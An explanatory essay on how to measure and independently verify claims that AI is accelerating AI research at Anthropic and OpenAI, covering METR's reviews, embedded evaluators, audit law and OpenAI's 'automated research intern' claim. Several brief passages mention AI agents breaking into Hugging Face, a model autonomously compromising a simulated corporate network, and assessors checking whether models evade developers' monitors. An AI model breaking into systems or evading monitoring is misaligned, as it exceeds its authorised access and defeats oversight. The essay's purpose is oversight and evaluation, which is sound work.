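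Counting failed projects can change the measured effect of AI on research speed. Suppose two groups of teams each start 40 projects. The teams with AI spend 10 days on each project, and 20 projects succeed. The teams without AI spend 15 days on each, and 30 succeed. If the company counts only the successes, research seems to go 1.5 times as fast with AI, because each project took 10 days instead of 15. But across all 40 projects, the teams with AI spent 400 days to get 20 successes, and the others spent 600 days to get 30. Both groups spent 20 days per success, so AI did not speed up research by that measure.

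Analysts running a trial should also decide, before they see any data, how to treat a team that never reports back, and they should publish how often this happened. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing response to a staff survey question as a negative one.

Projects inside one company also affect each other, which can distort a trial that gives AI to only some teams. If the teams with AI submit their experiments earlier and fill the cluster, the others have to wait longer. AI would then appear to speed up projects, even though the company finishes no more of them than before. Giving each group its own share of the machines would prevent this. It is harder to keep teams without AI from benefiting from it, because they would still use software that AI wrote earlier, so the trial would understate what AI has already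 contributed.

Even a perfect trial would measure how fast projects are completed, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast its models improve. Trial results and benchmark scores would still be much stronger evidence together than separately. If benchmark scores were rising twice as fast as before, but a trial showed that AI made projects only 1.1 times as fast, the company would have good reason to look for another cause. If the trial showed that AI doubled project speed, it would be much harder to argue that AI had little to do with the faster rise in scores.

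A company that believes AI doubles its speed will be reluctant to take it away from anyone to measure the effect. It could learn something from unplanned interruptions, such as an outage that leaves staff without their AI agents for a day. But staff can spend that day on reading and meetings they would have had to do anyway, so a short outage would make AI look less important than it is. A planned trial on a small part of the company's work would give clearer evidence with modest disruption.

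### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its measurements showed no sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration". To meet that standard, the pace must have doubled, AI must be the cause, and the faster pace must last. Failing any one of these conditions is enough for the negative finding, so it doesn't show that AI was having little effect.

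The card gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times the old pace, according to thezvi. This is a lower limit, so the pace could still have doubled. The finding is therefore best read as meaning only that Anthropic had not established a doubling.

Anthropic's risk report from August suggests that the judgement was close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly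 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's figure for October was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled. A company that reports only whether its central estimate is above 2 would answer "no" despite that 40% chance.

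The estimates also depend on which models they include. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR explained its own figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three of these: one finished training in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October. So at least one of them existed when Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card. thezvi notes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

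Other choices in the analysis matter even more. Lorica reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. An estimate of 1.1 means hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 means the pace has nearly tripled. Someone who chose the method after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion about the threshold.

Requiring that AI cause the doubling makes the threshold even harder to meet. If AI causes 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, the pace must reach 2.25 times its old level before AI alone has doubled it. Taken literally, Anthropic's September finding is therefore compatible with METR's November report, although most readers would find one reassuring and the other alarming.

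To check the finding, an outsider would need the score of every model, including unreleased ones, with the uncertainty in each score and the date the model finished training. Anthropic would also have to say which date it uses to separate the old pace from the new, and how the result changes with other reasonable dates. To test the cause, the outsider would need yearly figures for research staff, computing used for training, and computing used for experiments, along with the calculation of how much of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic would also have to define "sustained" before it knows the next model's score, for example as a doubled pace over at least a year and four models.

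After METR's report came out, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of its pace and where it stands against its policy. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An estimated range for the speedup, published with its assumptions, would express that uncertainty better than another verdict on whether the pace has doubled.

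## Measurement and review by outsiders

Readers of Anthropic's analysis of its own pace still rely on a company's judgement of itself, however careful the analysis is. Outsiders can check that judgement by testing a model, running a controlled trial that compares people who have AI with people who don't, or reviewing the evidence behind the developer's claim.

These checks cover different steps between AI use and faster progress. A test comes before the first step, since it shows what a model can do before anyone has put it to work. A trial measures how much people's output changes, and one that times whole projects can also measure research speed. The last step is how fast a company's models improve. To check that, an outsider has to review the company's records, because only the company knows how good its unreleased models are and when it finished them. Unlike a tester, who can produce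 new evidence, a reviewer depends heavily on what the company hands over.

### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests is a cyber range, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

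AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved further along in its development. AISI reports that this checkpoint completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Luck can greatly affect a score based on ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so results from the first test range alone can't show that the newer checkpoint was better. Results from the second test range add to the evidence that it was. AISI concludes that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. A test result therefore applies to one checkpoint, and a reader who knows only the model's name may be looking at an outdated score.

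AISI designed the test and doesn't sell the model, which makes this better evidence than a company's own score. But the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended one. The test also measures only hacking. A model could complete every step without being able to improve how a laboratory trains its models.

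### Agents on unpublished research questions

Cyber ranges and the games in ARC-AGI-3 don't test the judgement that open-ended research requires. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results.

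Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the open web. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

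The agents made poor choices about what to pursue. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, then finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When they asked AI reviewers for criticism, the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats to their claims but kept the same approach.

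Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions before seeing any results. Nearly all who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but that didn't happen. Even researchers who study AI agents underestimated the agents' engineering ability. If a company had graded these two projects task by task, as Anthropic does for its index, it might have found that AI led most of the work, although neither project produced a publishable answer.

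Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Blind peer review would avoid that bias, but it is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw much the same failures. Both models are a generation behind, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do in December 2026. The study also doesn't show how much of AI development depends on questions like these. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents with poor research judgement could still speed up AI development a great deal.

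### A trial with 153 novices

To find out whether a model helps people, researchers have to study people using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group each person was in, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

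The trial found no clear difference between the groups on its main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, against five in the other group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could hardly have detected anything but a huge effect. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's, so AI could have cut the novices' chances by three-quarters or nearly tripled them.

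The researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis came after the main result, so it deserves less weight, and it is also compatible with no effect.

The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology benchmarks didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. Like METR's 2025 trial of developers, it tested models that are now out of date. That makes it poor evidence about the models of late 2026, so a company couldn't use it to show that its newest model poses no danger.

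### METR's review of the February risk report

A reviewer of a company's own evidence can go further along the chain, but only if the evidence is good. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers a report from February, when Anthropic's best released model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that there was a "very low" risk of this model, or any of its weaker ones, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

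The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, Anthropic would have seen a unanimous "unlikely", even though a 40% chance is not very low.

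The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards that answer. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, a stricter level of safeguards in its policy. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't object to Anthropic stating the purpose, but thought this framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

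Five of the 16 nevertheless chose an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their view of the model's prospects on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that people may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

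Following up with only one side would bias the count even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 believe the model could cross the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three believers and three non-believers then choose the high answer. If the company questions only those six, it corrects the three non-believers' answers but counts three believers instead of four, because it never questions the believer who chose the low answer by mistake.

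One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but Anthropic had written in the report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR proposed the more accurate statement that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to make this correction and published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction.

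METR also found a gap in the argument. Even if no model could replace a researcher, AI might run all the experiments while people chose only the direction, which could speed up progress enormously. Everyone Anthropic surveyed could therefore have correctly answered "no" while the danger the question was meant to detect was growing.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. METR reached its own conclusion using its tests of the model and several months of public use, during which there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so Anthropic was right but didn't have good enough grounds for its confidence at the time.

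Readers who distrust AI companies usually look for exaggeration, but they should be just as sceptical of a convenient finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. In this survey, the coarse answers, the framing and the one-sided follow-up all made it easier for Anthropic to reach that conclusion. To use invented numbers, suppose a survey of this kind finds nobody who believes the model has crossed the threshold 95% of the time when it is far away and 60% of the time when it is close. The likelihood ratio in favour of "far" is then about 1.6, which makes the result hardly better evidence than the boastful announcement in the earlier example.

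METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1%". It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and records of things that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and because the process was a pilot, it could also veto publication. It made no redactions and let METR publish. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto easy to notice. METR said it wanted to limit such powers to redactions in future.

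The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review doesn't cover.

### What independence requires

Whether an outside check deserves to be called independent depends on five conditions.

Outside evaluators must choose the tests themselves. An evaluator who can only repeat the company's tests will find mistakes in the calculations, but not what the company failed to test. The evaluator may also need to keep the tests secret, since a company that sees them can train its model on similar problems. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which, according to three Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

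Outside reviewers also need access to the strongest internal model. Kirgis and colleagues used models that anyone could pay for. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace was higher than Anthropic's own because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Reviewers need raw logs because a summary can hide what they are looking for, as the summary of Anthropic's survey did. In an earlier review, METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust and conceded that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

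But access to logs is of little use without time to read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

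Depending on a company for income can compromise an evaluator. Even METR, which takes no payment, relies on free access and credits that a company could withdraw. Few organisations can work unpaid, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. One solution would be to fund evaluators through a levy on all large developers and have a separate body hire and assign them.

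Finally, evaluators must be free to publish. If ten outside reviews support a company's claims and ten don't, and the company blocks five of the critical ones, two-thirds of the published reviews will support the company instead of half. METR insisted that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, partly because a nondisclosure agreement covered all of it and METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

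### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. The two companies have since kept that promise to very different degrees.

Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, which improved during the negotiations. Both companies had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce test the behaviour of AI systems, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the terms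 with the five conditions, using extracts from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | METR can report on risks, incidents and the company's practices | Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
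| Strongest internal model | Access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk staff, but not to model architecture | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints |
| Raw logs | Broad, but without customer data or legally privileged documents | Selected training and monitoring records |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion |
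| Freedom to publish | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Apollo may face redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's other partnerships are weaker than the one with METR. It has designed three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

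Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of tie in an open letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose business over an unwelcome finding.

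According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data where the work requires it. But OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that short projects without access to Slack give assessors far less access than an employee has.

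Staff may also say less in interviews after seeing colleagues dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissals. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The assessors in OpenAI's programme are examining whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect it. Their task doesn't include measuring how much AI contributes to OpenAI's research or how fast its models improve. This is the programme's biggest limitation for anyone trying to judge whether AI is speeding up research. Apollo's work takes four months and Transluce's six weeks, so neither would finish before late December even if both started on the day of the announcement. METR's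 work at Anthropic has already produced an estimate of the pace of improvement and of AI's part in it.

### What an audit law can add

Both companies made their promises voluntarily and can narrow them, as OpenAI's critics say it has done. In September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That accord is also voluntary, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

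Legislators can make audits compulsory, as the Illinois audit law aims to do. A company covered by such a requirement no longer decides whether to let an auditor in. But a duty to hire an auditor doesn't by itself satisfy any of the five conditions. A reader should check the law's text for who selects and pays the auditor, whether the audit covers unreleased models, what records the company must hand over, and how much of the result is made public.

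An auditor asked to confirm that a company follows its own safety framework can give a clean report even if the framework's threshold is so vague that no result would clearly cross it. Such an audit would still be useful because it might reveal that the company had skipped a test it promised to run, but it wouldn't measure acceleration.

Financial auditing rules offer a partial model for outside evaluation of AI. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also makes a committee of the board, rather than management, responsible for hiring the auditor. A similar rule for AI would probably exclude an evaluator that has a joint business group with the developer it evaluates.

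Unlike financial auditors, who apply detailed accounting rules, AI evaluators have no comparable standards. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to be sure test results mean much outside the test settings. MINT Lab reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has made a start by defining four levels of assurance for audits. If evaluators adopted such a scale, readers could tell a quick look at a company's documents from a long investigation with access to its systems.

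### Confidential evidence and public conclusions

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Customers and employees also have a right to privacy.

Unfortunately, computing and training records are exactly what an outsider needs to work out whether AI caused an acceleration.

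A reviewer can examine the evidence in confidence and publish the conclusions. Suppose a company doesn't want rivals to know how fast the computing power it uses for training has grown. The reviewer could use the exact figures but publish only that this growth explains between 10% and 25% of the acceleration. Readers would have what they need to judge the claim, without competitors learning much about the company's machines.

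Readers can trust such a conclusion only if the reviewer discloses what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had no further information redacted that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they at least know whether it would matter. The reviewer should also list the records it requested but didn't get. The company should be able to remove dangerous or commercially valuable details, but it should never be able to remove the reviewer's conclusions.

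Somebody other than the company needs to settle disputes about what counts as sensitive. A reviewer could send the complete report to a public body such as AISI, which could rule on each redaction without making the material public. That body could also give a second team access to the same records and ask it to repeat the most important calculations. This would be especially useful for estimates like METR's 80%, which depend on judgement as well as data. If the two teams reached very different answers, they could publish the gap without revealing the company's secrets.

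## One claim examined: OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term to mean a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would keep a skilled person busy for a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company did everything itself, from choosing the goal to grading the result.

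The definition supplies two of the six things that make a claim testable, a kind of task and a role for people, and the announcement supplies a third, a date. Neither states a success rate, a limit on how much direction people may give, a comparison with work done without AI, or a result that would have shown the goal was unmet. The word "can" would be accurate even if the system had finished only one three-day task out of 20.

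### How the wording changed

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) gave the goal as "an intern-level research assistant" by September 2026. Pachocki said the system was meant to significantly accelerate human research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that take a person a few days. The task length was public by then, so OpenAI didn't choose it after seeing its results.

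The definition is still weaker than the early descriptions in two ways. A system can meet it without speeding up research, and it replaces "autonomous" with "under human direction". The second change matters less, because an intern has a supervisor and some of the earlier wording may be the journalists' own. The goal for 2028 has softened too. The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher that would run independent projects, and OpenAI now describes one that works "under human supervision".

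OpenAI had reasons to declare success. Bellan notes that it announced the goal on the day it finished restructuring as a public benefit corporation. In the same livestream, it announced plans for enormous spending on computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when someone asked when AGI would arrive, Altman offered the goal of an automated researcher by 2028 in place of a definition. Missing the intern deadline would have cast doubt on the 2028 goal.

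*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed how often its agents needed help, and that Pachocki published a warning about the dangers of faster AI progress at the same time. A company that only wanted to impress would probably have left both out. But with a public deadline and a definition this loose, OpenAI would quite likely have announced success whether or not the claim was true. The announcement's likelihood ratio is therefore not far above one, and the data published with it matter much more.

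### Spending and running time

OpenAI's best data is on how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on customer prices, which may be well above OpenAI's own costs. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including some managers and people who build its infrastructure.

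Agents also ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, a ratio that was below one until June. This is equivalent to less than one agent per person running non-stop. An agent that runs all week accumulates 21 eight-hour days while a person works five, so one such agent per researcher would bring the ratio to 4.2. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly describes the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

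Use kept growing after the announcement. OpenAI published an update on 18 November, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on ixbt.com, reports that median spending had reached about $2,400 a day in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays for each researcher per calendar day. That is about eight per working day for someone who works five days a week, so comparing 5.7 directly with September's 3.1 would understate the growth.

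OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this measure would make planning look small even if agents did a lot of it. However, OpenAI also says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which suggests that agents do little of the planning.

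### More code and more experiments

OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. If computing power grows by 50% and the average experiment stays the same size, the same people can run 50% more experiments without help from agents.

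The record came in an unusual month. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible hacking abilities, and over the next week the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. If the replacement runs were smaller, researchers may have started more experiments because they couldn't run the large ones. A breakdown of experiments by size would show whether that happened.

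The most persuasive evidence that the agents are useful is that researchers ask their colleagues for help less often. They now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. If the agents had given poor answers, researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues. But technical questions take little time to answer, so the decline is weak evidence that agents can do tasks that take days.

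None of these figures shows that OpenAI's models are improving faster. The company warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with them. According to the ixbt.com article, OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, and the difference may come partly from the two versions of the index and the different starting dates.

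### Success rates stop at a working day

The definition is about completed tasks, so success rates are the most relevant evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded in sessions from January to July and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

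The success rate covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Long research tasks may be especially likely to be classed as uncertain, because it can take weeks to find out whether a result holds up.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate, or delegate harder ones as they come to trust it, which lowers the rate. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned in November that such changes could explain part of its improvement.

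The bigger problem is task length. The longest tasks for which OpenAI states a result in words in its September post take four to eight hours, and press accounts of the November update give no results for longer ones. "A few days" suggests something like 24 working hours, three to six times as long. OpenAI therefore reports no success rate for the one ability it says it built that would separate an intern from a good coding assistant, the ability to complete tasks that take days.

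The November figures allow a rough guess at how often agents could complete a three-day task alone. In October, agents working without help succeeded at 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. The odds of success therefore fell from 0.85 to 0.54 when task length doubled. If they kept falling at that rate, agents would complete about 17% of 24-hour tasks without help. The same calculation with the March figures, 23% and 13%, gives about 3%. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, but they suggest that unaided success on a three-day task was uncommon when OpenAI made its announcement.

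The closest thing to evidence about longer work is an example in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, in which agents let researchers test experimental tools in one day instead of several. That is a real saving on a multi-day job, but one example doesn't show how often agents fail at such jobs. The article also reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

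### Naam's 15 minutes

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam draws a much less flattering figure from the September data. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. By his calculations, their success rate over the first seven months of the year was 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, and the result for July alone was similar.

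In November, after OpenAI had published more data, Naam estimated the 80% horizon at 16 minutes. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. OpenAI had also updated its method, so the 15- and 16-minute figures can't be read as a trend.

A horizon of about 15 minutes can be consistent with OpenAI's claim that its system can do several days' work, because Naam measures what agents do reliably and alone, and OpenAI's definition requires neither. If a 24-hour task consisted of 96 steps of 15 minutes, and an agent succeeded at each step 80% of the time, about 19 steps would go wrong on average, so the agent would almost never finish by itself. A person who could see at once which steps had failed and fix each in ten minutes would spend a little over three hours on the task. If she also had to spend ten minutes checking every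 step, she would spend about 19 hours and save less than five.

Real failures aren't spread this evenly. If they were, agents could hardly complete a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Still, both arrangements in the example are "under human direction", and only the first would be much use to a busy researcher. With enough direction, even a fairly weak coding tool could take part in a project lasting several days, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the work the person can do before the system stops counting as an intern.

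Naam's figure therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but it is strong evidence against the popular reading of it, in which a researcher hands over a project and collects the result days later. Naam uses the figure mainly against forecasts that AI will soon improve itself without people. That objection is fair, because such an AI would have to complete long chains of tasks with nobody to catch its mistakes.

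Staff opinion is more favourable. In a poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. If they are right, the model is worth more to them than an intern. But a researcher can value an assistant that answers hundreds of small questions instantly, even if it can't be trusted with a three-day task.

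In a larger survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team, according to the ixbt.com article. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. That is a substantial gain, but it is a rough estimate and, like every such estimate in this field, depends on people guessing what they would have done without AI.

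### How far the claim holds

The evidence supports much of OpenAI's claim. Its researchers use agents heavily, and the agents complete many well-defined technical tasks of up to a working day and have taken over some of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do. Researchers' accounts of who had the ideas also fit the description of an intern. According to Infobae, the researchers who were interviewed said that people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the models then helped carry them out. Some described developing ideas together with Codex, but only for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

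It is plausible that the agents can also complete tasks of a few days under direction, but OpenAI hasn't documented it. The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers some outside support, since its agents worked for six days and did the engineering for complete papers. Those agents failed mainly at choosing what to pursue, and a well-defined task leaves less of that to the agent. The claim as worded is therefore probably true, largely because it requires so little. The stronger claim, that the system usually finishes such tasks with only light supervision, is unproven, and the success rates on shorter tasks give reason to doubt it.

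The claim that agents speed up OpenAI's research as a whole is also plausible. OpenAI puts it modestly, saying that many of its staff have this impression and that its findings are consistent with it.

Other people have made the claim stronger than OpenAI did. In October, Pachocki, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others published a paper calling for government oversight of automated AI research. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news article about the paper, says OpenAI had reported that its systems "systematically" completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The article turns a statement about what a system can do under direction into one about what it regularly does, and leaves out the direction. OpenAI didn't claim that its intern works alone, replaces researchers or chooses what to study, or that progress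 had doubled.

### Records that would settle the rest

The most useful record would be a list of every task of 16 hours or more that researchers gave to agents in the month before the announcement, with the outcome of each. It would have to include tasks they abandoned and tasks with uncertain outcomes. A random sample of 40 such tasks would be enough to tell a system that usually succeeds from one that rarely does. If agents succeeded at 28 of the 40, the success rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%.

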